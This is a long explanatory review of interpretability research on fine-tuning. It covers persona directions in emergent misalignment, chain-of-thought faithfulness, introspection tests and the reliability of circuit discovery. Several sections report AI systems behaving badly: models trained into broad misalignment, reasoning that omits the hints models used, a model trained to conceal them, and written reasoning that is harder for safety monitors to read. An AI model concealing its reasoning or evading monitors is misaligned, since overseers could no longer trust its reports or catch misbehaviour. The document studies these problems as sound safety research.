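Steering shows what a feature can do, but not whether training has to use it. Nadaf tested this by removing a set of directions while Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was being trained on bad advice. To find the directions, Nadaf ran the model on the same answer with two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations over its tokens came only from the description of the speaker.

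Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference for each of four unrelated subjects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Information about the speaker's recklessness therefore has a similar form whether the subject is code or sport. A similar comparison between formal and casual writing gave a higher overlap of 0.801, so overlap across subjects is not unique to personas. However, most of the persona directions lay outside those for style.

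Without any intervention, training on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout training, the figure was 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This doesn't prove that misalignment spreads through a persona. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so there was nothing to spread. The experiment would be more convincing if the model had learned to give the bad advice, but only on the subject it was trained on. Nadaf also points out that the directions came from a chat model, so they existed before the harmful fine-tuning but don't necessarily date back to pretraining.

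Another of Nadaf's results fits the persona account better than the view that misalignment is an accidental by-product of learning each subject. With the total number of bad examples fixed, training one model on four subjects produced more general misalignment than merging separately trained models. This makes sense if the model is inferring what kind of speaker gives such advice, because someone who gives bad advice on medicine, money and sport is more likely to be a bad adviser in general than someone who gives bad advice on only one of them.

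*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to play characters at all. Models answered questionnaires in the role of various characters. After training on harmful data, they chose extreme ratings more often and answered less consistently when asked the same question again in the same role. In one model, Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters also varied along fewer dimensions than in the original model or in one trained on harmless data. Such damage would affect the machinery that simulates all characters, not just which character the model selects.

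A post on *persona corruption and role miscasting* distinguishes between fine-tuning that makes every character behave worse and fine-tuning that leaves the characters alone but causes a bad one to appear in more situations. One test is to ask the model to play a kind nurse before and after fine-tuning. The nurse's advice should get worse if fine-tuning has corrupted all the characters, but stay good if it has only changed which character appears by default. Both could be true to some extent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether that persona will explain everything the trained model does.

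### Whether anything besides the persona has aims

Marks and colleagues discuss several behaviours that seem not to fit their account. Chatbots have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, an odd mistake for a character who is otherwise good at mathematics. One Claude model, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, said no, then said yes and apologised. Some meaningless strings of text make models comply with harmful requests, although it is hard to imagine a character who would find them persuasive.

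Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the limits of the simulator. An author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a character who reliably gets it right, and an actor given contradictory stage directions may perform incoherently. These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute. If human-like behaviour counts in its favour and strange behaviour counts as a bad performance, little could count against it. Marks and colleagues do give one example of evidence that would, namely text that serves some purpose other than portraying a character, such as a hidden message in a character's lines.

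A more troubling result comes from text in which the Assistant isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user about to flip a coin. On heads, the Assistant will get a probability problem of a kind that Claude tends to prefer, and on tails, it will have to help poison a city's water supply. The message ends just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it usually gave the higher probability to whichever result led to the preferred task, while the base model gave each result a probability of about 50%.

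A pure simulator should treat the coin as fair, since the Assistant's preferences can't affect how the user's coin lands. So post-training changed more than the lines the model writes for the Assistant. One explanation is that the language model itself has acquired aims and only plays the Assistant, which Marks and colleagues illustrate with an alien creature wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the model has no aims and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, but some of the Assistant's traits have spread to other text. The coin experiment is compatible with both explanations.

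There is also an intermediate possibility, called a router. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers then train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics, and Bob would truthfully say that he doesn't know. The user would see the same answer in both cases, but only the first involves a dishonest character. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter suggested training a probe to detect lies by the Assistant and checking whether it also responds to this kind of switch. If the probe didn't respond, developers who looked only for a lying character would miss the deception.

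Critics of the persona selection model mostly expect it to fail under heavy reinforcement learning (RL). RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without characters to draw on, since networks trained from random weights have learned to play superhuman chess and Go. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory as roughly true of current systems, but argues that much of a reasoning model's work has nothing to do with personas. To solve a problem, the model may generate an answer, write "wait", generate a different one and compare the two. A persona could influence which answers it considers and which it picks, but RL improves the search itself. The post also argues that pretraining text contains no real example of a superintelligent assistant, so a model that became one through RL would have to go beyond every character it had learned.

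Another commenter expects RL to distort the Assistant gradually rather than replace it with a different character. For example, the meaning of "honest" might shift until being honest no longer gets in the way of completing tasks. The commenter thinks the distinction between the Assistant and the language model would start to break down after enough of this distortion.

Marks and colleagues agree that much larger amounts of post-training could make their theory less useful. They say they did not notice this in 2025, when developers scaled up post-training substantially, but they describe this as an intuition, not a measurement. The research they cite is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. Donoway and colleagues found that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities.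 Neither study tested whether a model's aims had changed. A model could learn an entirely new way to solve chess puzzles and still use it only for the Assistant's goals, or it could acquire a new aim that relies only on old abilities, as a router might.

*The persona selection model* lists among its open questions what exactly a persona is and which kinds of learning its theory rules out. Without an answer to the second question, even finding a new mechanism in a chat model would not clearly count against the theory. Post-trained models do contain some features that their base models lack, under 1% of the total in one study, and many of these concern refusals or false information from users. Marks and colleagues say they don't know whether such features extend the Assistant's character or represent something the model learned from scratch.

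## What written reasoning and self-description show

A chain of thought is text that a model samples and then processes as input for its later tokens. The written steps may help produce the answer, or they may have nothing to do with it, even though they read like a record of how the model reached it.

A model's written reasoning can change while the process that settles its answer stays the same. Suppose a chatbot always agrees with its users, whatever reasoning it writes first. Its developers could train it to write a paragraph about legs and body segments before it replies to the spider message, and it would still answer "Yes". The process can also change without affecting the text. Another chatbot might write "Insects have six legs and spiders have eight" and then answer "No", both before and after further training. Before the training, it may have needed that sentence to reach its answer.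 Afterwards, it may answer "No" to any message that ends in "right?".

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give an example that looks like the first case. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to diagnose a man with a painful eye, choosing from five options. The question mentions a photograph, which this model cannot see. The model still wrote that the photograph showed a typical sign of herpes simplex, then answered "herpes zoster", a different disease. After fine-tuning on a reading-comprehension dataset, it wrote almost the same sentence about eye pain ten times and again answered "herpes zoster". Neither answer follows from the text before it. The two answers could match by coincidence, but the written steps are a poor guide to how the model reached either one.

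### Cutting, altering and replacing the steps

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Most tests of faithfulness change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or replaced it with filler.

Suppose a boy has 5 cards, his brother has 3 fewer, and a model must work out how many they have together. It writes 5 − 3 = 2 as its first step and then answers 7. If a researcher changes the 2 to a 1 and the model then answers 6, it is using the written step. If it still answers 7, it must be getting the number some other way.

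Lanham and colleagues found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and not at all in others. Replacing the reasoning with a row of full stops removed the gain in accuracy, so the extra tokens alone did not produce that gain.

Lobo and colleagues show three such tests on one medical question, using a copy of GPT-3.5 that they had fine-tuned on medical exams. A girl has fallen on her hand, her wrist hurts and her X-rays look normal. The model's chain of thought has four steps:

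1. It restates the facts of the case.
2. It suspects a fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist.
3. It notes that early X-rays can miss this fracture.
4. It recommends a cast and another X-ray in two weeks, which is one of the options.

The model chose the same option when the researchers kept only the first step, when they replaced the other three steps with dots, and when they reworded those three steps. The first two results are evidence that the model didn't rely on the written reasoning, because it didn't need the missing steps, but the third is evidence that it did, because the answer shouldn't depend on the exact wording.

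The first test's score is i/N, where N is the number of steps and i is the first step after which the model already gives its final answer. Here the score is 1/4. It can't go lower because the test always keeps the first step, even though that step only repeats the question here.

A low score also doesn't show that the later steps describe the wrong process. It shows only that the model didn't need to write down the inference that there was a hidden fracture. The model may well have made that inference within its layers, from the same facts, before it wrote anything about a fracture.

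A hint test looks for a cause that the written reasoning leaves out. Researchers find questions where a hint changes the model's answer, as Gupta and colleagues did, and then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. A chain of thought can do well on the earlier tests and still fail this one. If a hint leads the model to write a false argument for option B, and the model then relies on that argument, removing the argument will change the answer, but the text still omits the reason the model argued for B.

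### Written reasoning after fine-tuning

Lobo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately on school mathematics (GSM8K), reading comprehension (CosmosQA) and medical exams (MedQA). All three models had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison is between models that were fine-tuned both before and after this training.

The table shows Llama's accuracy, in percent, when Lobo and colleagues trained and tested it on the same dataset. The figures are from the first version of the paper, dated November 2024.

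| Dataset | Direct answer, before | Direct answer, after | With written steps, before | With written steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50.7 | 65.0 | 80.2 | 67.8 |
| CosmosQA | 83.6 | 90.0 | 77.8 | 61.8 |
| MedQA | 53.0 | 58.4 | 64.2 | 57.4 |

In all three cases, the model got better at answering directly and worse at answering after written reasoning. On GSM8K, writing out the steps raised the score by 29.5 points before training and by only 2.8 afterwards. GPT-4 hardly changed, with differences between −2.8 and +1.8 points across all the datasets. GPT-3.5 lost up to 14.4 points.

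A model's chains of thought can make it seem to have lost knowledge that it still has. In the largest drop, Llama's accuracy on medical questions with written steps fell from 64.2% to 16.0% after training on CosmosQA, which is worse than guessing among five options. Without written steps, it fell only from 53.0% to 50.1%. The training had mostly damaged Llama's ability to write a useful chain of thought, rather than its medical knowledge. The ten near-identical sentences about eye pain also came from a model trained on CosmosQA.

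Fine-tuning had little effect on faithfulness in the two GPT models. In Llama, training on CosmosQA or MedQA generally made the answer less sensitive to cutting the written reasoning short or replacing it with filler. Lobo and colleagues interpret this as a decline in faithfulness and write in their abstract that it points to "potential shifts in internal mechanisms". They acknowledge that they did not examine those mechanisms.

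Repetition is a simpler explanation for at least part of the decline. If a model writes the same sentence ten times, removing the last seven copies takes away no information, so the answer will probably stay the same however closely the model attends to its text. Each checkpoint wrote its own chain of thought, so the test can't distinguish a model that ignores good reasoning from one that has written nothing worth using. Giving both checkpoints the same prewritten steps would distinguish these cases.

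Lobo and colleagues suggest that CosmosQA and MedQA did more damage than GSM8K because they require less complex reasoning. But the learning rate they list for MedQA is 20 times the rate for GSM8K, and CosmosQA had more than three times as many training examples as GSM8K. As with the models that count letters, heavier training may have mattered more than the subject of the training data.

### Whether models mention the hints they use

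Training can also make a model more likely to mention what influenced its answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put cues into multiple-choice questions. When a cue affected the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. The two models come from the same base, so the difference must come from later training. They also found some evidence that training with reward models, which score replies by predicted human approval, makes a model less likely to mention cues.

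This is a large change in the text, but it is weak evidence about how the cue works. The same attention heads could carry the cue's influence in both models, even if only R1 mentions the cue.

R1 still didn't mention the cue 41% of the time. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also used hints to test reasoning models and reached the conclusion stated in the title. Chua and Evans are more optimistic, but caution that describing cues is only one aspect of faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research in which faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and type of reasoning, so a single percentage is a poor measure of a model's faithfulness.

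The type of training seems to affect how much a model relies on its written reasoning. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studied analytical and commonsense problems, where written reasoning often does little to improve accuracy. Distilled models relied heavily on what they wrote, while instruction-tuned models and other reasoning models often used the text only to justify an answer that was already settled.

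By September 2026, the question mattered in practice to developers who monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This finding came largely from tests designed to strain the monitoring, and Astra was better aligned in OpenAI's other evaluations. A model that is harder to monitor therefore isn't necessarily behaving worse, but OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

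Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times and so can do more computation before it writes a token. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until none of a model's reasoning appears as readable text.

A small experiment shows how hard it is to find the internal change behind misleading text. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a model to use hints while writing plausible reasoning that never mentions them. They then examined it with an interpretability tool fitted to the original model. They assumed that training had added new computation wherever the tool failed to reconstruct the activations. The tool found differences in a few late layers, but the part specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change, and the tool couldn't distinguish it from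 harmless changes in format.

Singhal and Kumar also report that the pattern of differences was nearly the same for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971. They take this as proof that the model conceals hints in the same way whatever their content. But a change in format would also appear in both conditions, and most of the measured change isn't specific to hints, so we would expect a high correlation anyway.

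### Models trained on risky choices

A model can also describe itself directly. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices between a safe option and a risky one, such as a guaranteed $50 or a gamble that pays either $150 or nothing. The models answered with a single letter, and nothing in the training data described their attitude to risk. According to Cocola (2025), who ran a follow-up with two of the same datasets, the models could still report afterwards that they were risk-seeking.

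Cocola trained versions of GPT-4o to prefer either risk or safety. One dataset, Choices, covers varied situations, including a choice between a galaxy with 100 stars and one with either 200 or none. The other, Lotteries, contains only probabilities and payoffs. Tests on new examples confirmed that the models had learned their preferences from both datasets.

Their self-descriptions were less consistent. Cocola told each model that it had been fine-tuned to have a certain attitude to such choices, then asked it 100 times to describe that attitude in one word. The risk-seeking model trained on Choices most often answered "bold". Models trained on Lotteries most often answered "optimistic", whichever preference they had learned. When Cocola asked for a rating from 0 (completely averse to risk) to 10 (completely risk-seeking), the Choices models again gave clearer answers.

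Training on Choices also affected answers unrelated to gambles. The risk-seeking model became more likely to prefer a fast-paced, high-risk career and "alternative conspiracy media". Cocola then trained a model towards risk for 16 steps and towards safety for another 16. With Choices, the model's preference for risk and its broader preferences rose and fell together. The connection was weaker with Lotteries.

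Cocola suggests that the self-description comes with a change of persona. Training on many kinds of risky choice would make the Assistant a bolder character, which both takes gambles and calls itself bold. The model could then produce both outputs without inspecting their common cause. The results fit this explanation better than the idea that these models were detecting whatever made them choose the gamble. If they were, the Lotteries models should also have described themselves correctly, because they had learned the preference too. However, this is one informal experiment, and Lotteries may have had a weaker effect overall.

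Developers never trained the model to say "bold", so the word's appearance shows that training affected more than the choice between A and B. But the word is still an output, like the answer about conspiracy media, and gives no direct information about what changed inside the model.

### Planting a thought and asking about it

A better test of introspection is to create a known internal state and see whether the model reports it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic study, did this by adding a direction that represents a concept to a model's activations. The researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. On control trials, they injected nothing.

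Models sometimes detected the injection and named the concept. In one example, the researchers injected the concept of writing in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought before the injection had affected any of its text. It therefore can't have inferred this from its own output. Some other models also succeeded, but less often.

Adding the direction for "ocean" makes a model more likely to write about the ocean, whether or not it has noticed anything unusual. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore counts a trial as a success only if the model says it noticed a thought, and says so before or while naming the concept. A reply that denies any injected thought but mentions having "usual thoughts" about the right word counts as a failure.

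A model's denials can also be wrong. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the earlier part of a conversation, and later asked it about them. The model usually denied that anything had happened. But when the researchers applied the logit lens to its middle layers, they found clear signs that it had detected the injection. These signs weakened in the last few layers.

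They then gave the model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect. Its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. It also got better at identifying which of nine concepts they had injected. The information its answers carried about the concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, although perfect identification would take log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits.

The document didn't change any weights, so a model can start reporting an internal state it had denied, even though it could already detect that state. If fine-tuning had changed its answers in the same way, someone might easily have concluded that training had given the model a new ability to introspect.

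### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) looks for internal states that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. The method, called the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the final vectors at that position and later ones. Averaging this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for each layer. For an activation h and the unembedding matrix W, the lens computes

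lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling of the vector. A high score for a word means that the activation tends to make the model say that word at some point, not necessarily next. The logit lens leaves out J and so assumes that every layer uses the same format.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote only the numbers when told to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model counted, the lens showed "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". In another model, trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

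These representations are a small part of what the model computes. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked them, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. So even an honest self-report would leave out most of the processing.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared a base model with its post-trained version. After post-training, the Assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared while the model was still processing the user's message, before it had written any of its reply. Post-training may still have changed only how the model uses existing representations, since a base model can presumably represent a character's empathy too. J also depends on all the later layers, so if it is computed separately for each model, a word could appear where the activation hasn't changed but later layers have started to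 turn it into that word.

Their most direct evidence on self-description comes from training a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour. After the training, the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" in those situations, and removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement.

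Here, training on the self-description changed the model's behaviour, whereas in Betley and colleagues' experiment the self-description changed after training on behaviour. The removal test shows, as Cocola's questions could not, that the representations created by the new reflections also affect what the model does. It doesn't show that the reflections are accurate. A model trained to call itself honest may become more honest as a result, but the description came from the training rather than from the model observing itself. The method mainly covers concepts that fit into a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

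## Telling a changed mechanism from an artefact of measurement

Suppose researchers search for the circuit behind the spider answer before and after fine-tuning, and the two circuits share only 40% of their connections. Fine-tuning may have changed the mechanism, but the search method could also explain the difference, because two searches of the same unchanged model can find circuits that overlap just as little. Researchers therefore need to know how much circuits vary between searches of an unchanged model before they can attribute any difference to training.

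### One small network, thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check the possible circuits one by one. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They ran each possible circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs can have the values 0, 1 and 2. If 1 and 2 both count as "on", the neuron computes OR, but if only 2 counts, it computes AND. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels, so the network had more than 45,000 explanations of this kind.

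Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is "a or b, but not both", and another is "a without b, or b without a". To test an algorithm, researchers change one of its intermediate values, make the matching change to the network's activations and check that the algorithm and the network still give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

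The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

Some of these explanations differ only in their labels. The neuron that adds its inputs does the same thing whether we call it OR or AND, and the network carries out one definite calculation for each input. Méloux and colleagues point out that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Comparing two checkpoints is more demanding. If a search returns one of the 85 circuits before training and another afterwards, we may learn nothing from the difference about what training did.

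Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale needs to show why.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

The problem does appear in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models on a simple copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with "D". The rule is the same whichever words fill the sequence, so the researchers varied the words, using four sets that ranged from rarer to more common in the models' training data and a fifth that mixed them. They searched for a circuit three times for each model and set, with new examples each time, which gave 75 circuits.

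The search starts with every connection between components and tests them one at a time. It replaces the signal along a connection with the signal from a text that lacks the repetition, and removes the connection if the output hardly changes.

The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. In the largest model, this overlap averaged 0.37 for circuits from different sets of words and 0.39 for circuits from the same set. The low overlap between sets therefore does not by itself show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. The difference between the two averages was statistically reliable in all five models, but never larger than 0.032.

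No weights changed in this study, so training can't have caused the low overlap. Wang and colleagues' study of fine-tuned Pythia had no such baseline, but these overlap figures can't simply serve as one, because that study used a different task and search method.

### Do the differences matter?

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the circuits did different things by running each one on the sets of words it hadn't come from. In the four larger models, a circuit's accuracy on those sets was on average only two or three percentage points lower than on the words it came from.

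The average obscures one large gap. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer sets reached 92% accuracy on the two more common sets, while circuits from the more common sets reached 72% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to size, because the circuits for rarer words kept more connections. Results from a second task, subject–verb agreement, support this explanation. Circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger in that task, and the gap reversed in four of the five models.

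In a stricter version of the test, the researchers started with the connections common to all five circuits and added those found in only one. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the words that circuit was found on and by 73.3 points on other words. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point. Connections that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones.

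Most of what the circuits can do depends on a core of shared connections, provided the core includes connections that only some of the circuits share. In the largest model, the connections common to all five circuits achieved only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five circuits recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy. The core includes many copying heads like those in the "Mr Dursley" example.

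The circuits probably look so different because the model has several routes for the same information. Removing one route does little damage while another remains, so small differences between examples can determine which route the search keeps. This would explain why, in the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches on the same set of words, yet each circuit was about as accurate on the other searches' test texts as on its own.

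Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the residual stream at the last position from a run on one set of words and put it into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two sets matched. But they made these swaps in the last quarter of the network, where the model may already have found the answer. The results show that the model stores the answer in the same format for rare and common words, but are weaker evidence that it finds the answer in the same way.

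### A case with two real mechanisms

Finding no difference means little unless these tests can detect one. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of the seven models that learned both rules, disabling the attention heads in three of the four layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLPs in those layers did the opposite.

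The tests found the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. But this is an easy case, because one rule depended on attention and the other on MLPs. Fine-tuning that replaced a single step in a longer process would be harder to detect.

Each circuit also had a small, unexplained advantage on its own words, between 1.6 and 2.9 points in the stricter transfer test. The researchers think it comes from how they replaced the signals of the missing connections, because it vanished when they set those signals to zero. But with zeros, the three largest models could barely do the task, so there was almost no advantage left to measure. With average signals, the advantage in those models was larger, about five to seven points, but not statistically significant. The tests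 rule out two largely separate mechanisms for rare and common words, but not a small specialised contribution.

The results also depend on what researchers keep when they test a circuit. In the largest model, the core common to all five circuits is 85 points more accurate when they keep every outgoing connection of each chosen component rather than only those the search selected. Prakash and colleagues kept whole heads when they tested the circuit for finding objects in boxes, so their test could not show whether training had rerouted the connections between those heads.

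Requiring matching parts can also be too strict when researchers compare different models. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) notes that two models can work in a similar way without much overlap in structure.

### Two heads or three

Other differences between models remain even after a much more careful search. In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the smallest set of attention heads that carries an answer. For example, they ran a model on "The capital of France is" and replaced the outputs of some heads at the last token with those from the same sentence about another country. The swap succeeds if the model then scores the other country's capital above Paris. They define circuit size as the number of heads in the smallest set for which the swap succeeds more than 90% of the time.

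Three Qwen2.5 models recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two attention heads, while the models with 0.5 and 3 billion each needed three. The number also differed between models of the same size. To work out who received a gift, GPT-2 small needed three heads, but five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, needed only two.

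Circuit size is counted in whole heads, so a small change in success rate can look like a large change in the circuit. He and colleagues followed one of those five models through the second half of its training, this time requiring a success rate above 95%. The best pair of heads succeeded 95.8% of the time at the first of these checkpoints, about 94% at the next three and 96.3% at the last. The circuit size therefore rose from two to three and then returned to two, while accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. Comparing only the first two checkpoints would have shown the circuit growing by half, although the best pair's success rate had fallen by only about two percentage points.

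### When an experiment can settle the question

He and colleagues also worked out when an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism. They define a certificate as a rule for declaring the claim true. If the claim is false, the probability of declaring it true must be at most α, however long the experiment runs.

Consider the claim that some pair of heads carries the answer more than 90% of the time. Many possible mechanisms would make this claim false. The hardest to rule out is the one whose experimental results would look most like those of the real model. He and colleagues measure how different the results would look, per trial, with KL divergence:

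D* = max over w of inf over θ′ of Σ w_a KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a)

Here θ is the real mechanism and θ′ is an alternative that would make the claim false. The sum covers the available interventions a, where w_a is the share of trials given to a and P is the distribution of its results. D* is the distance from θ to the closest θ′ when researchers divide their trials among the interventions in the most informative way.

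If D* is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. He and colleagues built two small networks with different internal structures that give identical responses at a chosen moment, whatever the input. Someone who sees only those responses can never tell the networks apart, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

If D* is above zero, a certificate that is sure to confirm the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

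log(1/α) / D*

trials, using the natural logarithm. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, this is 3.0/0.01, or about 300 trials. If the closest rival is harder to distinguish and D* is only 0.001, the minimum is about 3,000. Greater certainty is cheaper. With D* = 0.01, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the minimum only from 300 to about 460.

For a claim about heads, D* depends on how far the best set's success rate is above the threshold. If a pair succeeds 95% of the time and the threshold is 90%, D* is about 0.017 and the minimum is about 180 trials. If the pair succeeds 91% of the time, the minimum is more than 5,000 trials.

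### What the certificates cover

He and colleagues tested the method on seven chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They first searched for promising sets of heads and estimated how often each set worked. Before running new trials, they recorded their claims and the number of trials they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each. In all three failures, the threshold was 98% and the best sets succeeded just over 98% of the time.

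He and colleagues registered only claims that their preliminary data already supported, so this success rate doesn't mean that 99% of claims about circuits are true. The audits do show that certification is practical and that the number of trials it requires is predictable. That number fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims. He and colleagues also certified claims about the internal basis of refusals in several of the models.

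The usual practice is less reliable. Researchers test all the candidate sets on one batch of prompts and accept the claim if any set scores above the threshold. With hundreds of candidates, one may well pass by luck. In tests by He and colleagues, this practice accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Their own method accepted none of these claims in 3,600 audits.

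Establishing an exact circuit size requires more than one certificate. Researchers can show that three heads are enough by finding one set of three that works, but to show that no smaller set is enough, they also have to rule out every individual head and every pair, which took between 110,000 and 330,000 trials per model. Each certificate has a 5% chance of error, so the chance that an exact size is wrong can be as high as 15%.

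Even a correct circuit size is weak evidence about the algorithm. Suppose the circuit has two heads in one model and three in another. The heads in both models might move the country's name to the last position, where an MLP turns it into the capital. Or the heads in one model might move the capital itself, because earlier layers have already looked it up. The swap would succeed in either case, and because it leaves the MLPs and all earlier positions untouched, it can't show what they contribute. Models with the same circuit size may also use different algorithms, just as networks with the same accuracy can add by either the Clock or the Pizza method.

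### A protocol for one fine-tuned model

These results suggest how to test whether fine-tuning changed the mechanism behind the chatbot's answer to the spider message.

The researchers should first decide at what level to describe the model's reasoning. A reasonable choice is the sequence of steps, such as recalling what a spider is, comparing that with the user's claim and choosing an answer. They should register this choice, their tests and their pass marks somewhere that records the date, because readers had no such check on the rules in Gupta and colleagues' study. Preliminary data can help them set the pass marks, but they need new examples for the final tests.

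Both checkpoints should then read the same messages, in a format that both can answer. The researchers measure the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" at the point where the reply begins. They can test whether this gap depends on the truth of the claim by comparing pairs such as "A spider is an insect, right?" and "A beetle is an insect, right?" In the earlier checkpoint, the gap may not depend on the truth, in which case the researchers have no circuit for judging the claim to find on these messages. They would have to look for the recall step with a neutral question, such as "What kind of animal is a spider?"

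The next step is to measure how much the circuits found in one checkpoint vary, by repeating the search on separate examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.58 between circuits from two halves of the same data, compared with 0.026 for random sets of connections. Fine-tuning a second copy of the chatbot on ordinary conversations without corrections would show how much circuits change after training of any kind.

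The researchers can then run each checkpoint's circuit in the other checkpoint. Suppose the fine-tuned model's own circuit reproduces 90% of its performance, and the earlier checkpoint's circuit reproduces only 78%. This 12-point shortfall means little if scores from repeated searches of one model differ by 15 points, but more if they differ by 4. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, which compares versions of a task, treats a failed transfer as possible evidence of distinct mechanisms only when the shortfall exceeds this kind of noise in both directions. The same rule would work for two checkpoints.

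Swapping activations between the checkpoints, in both directions, tests whether the chosen components affect the answer in the same way. Random sets of components from the same layers serve as controls. These sets need careful selection, because Gupta and colleagues' attention swaps between checkpoints failed their first control test when the random sets included an influential layer. The formula for certificates gives a rough minimum for the number of messages needed. If the swap's true reversal rate is 60%, certifying that it reverses more than half of answers takes an average of at least about 150 messages.

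Finally, the researchers repeat the tests on held-out tasks, including true claims, neutral questions, other subjects, and messages that don't end in "right?". An explanation that works only for false claims about insects may describe a shortcut.

### How to read the results

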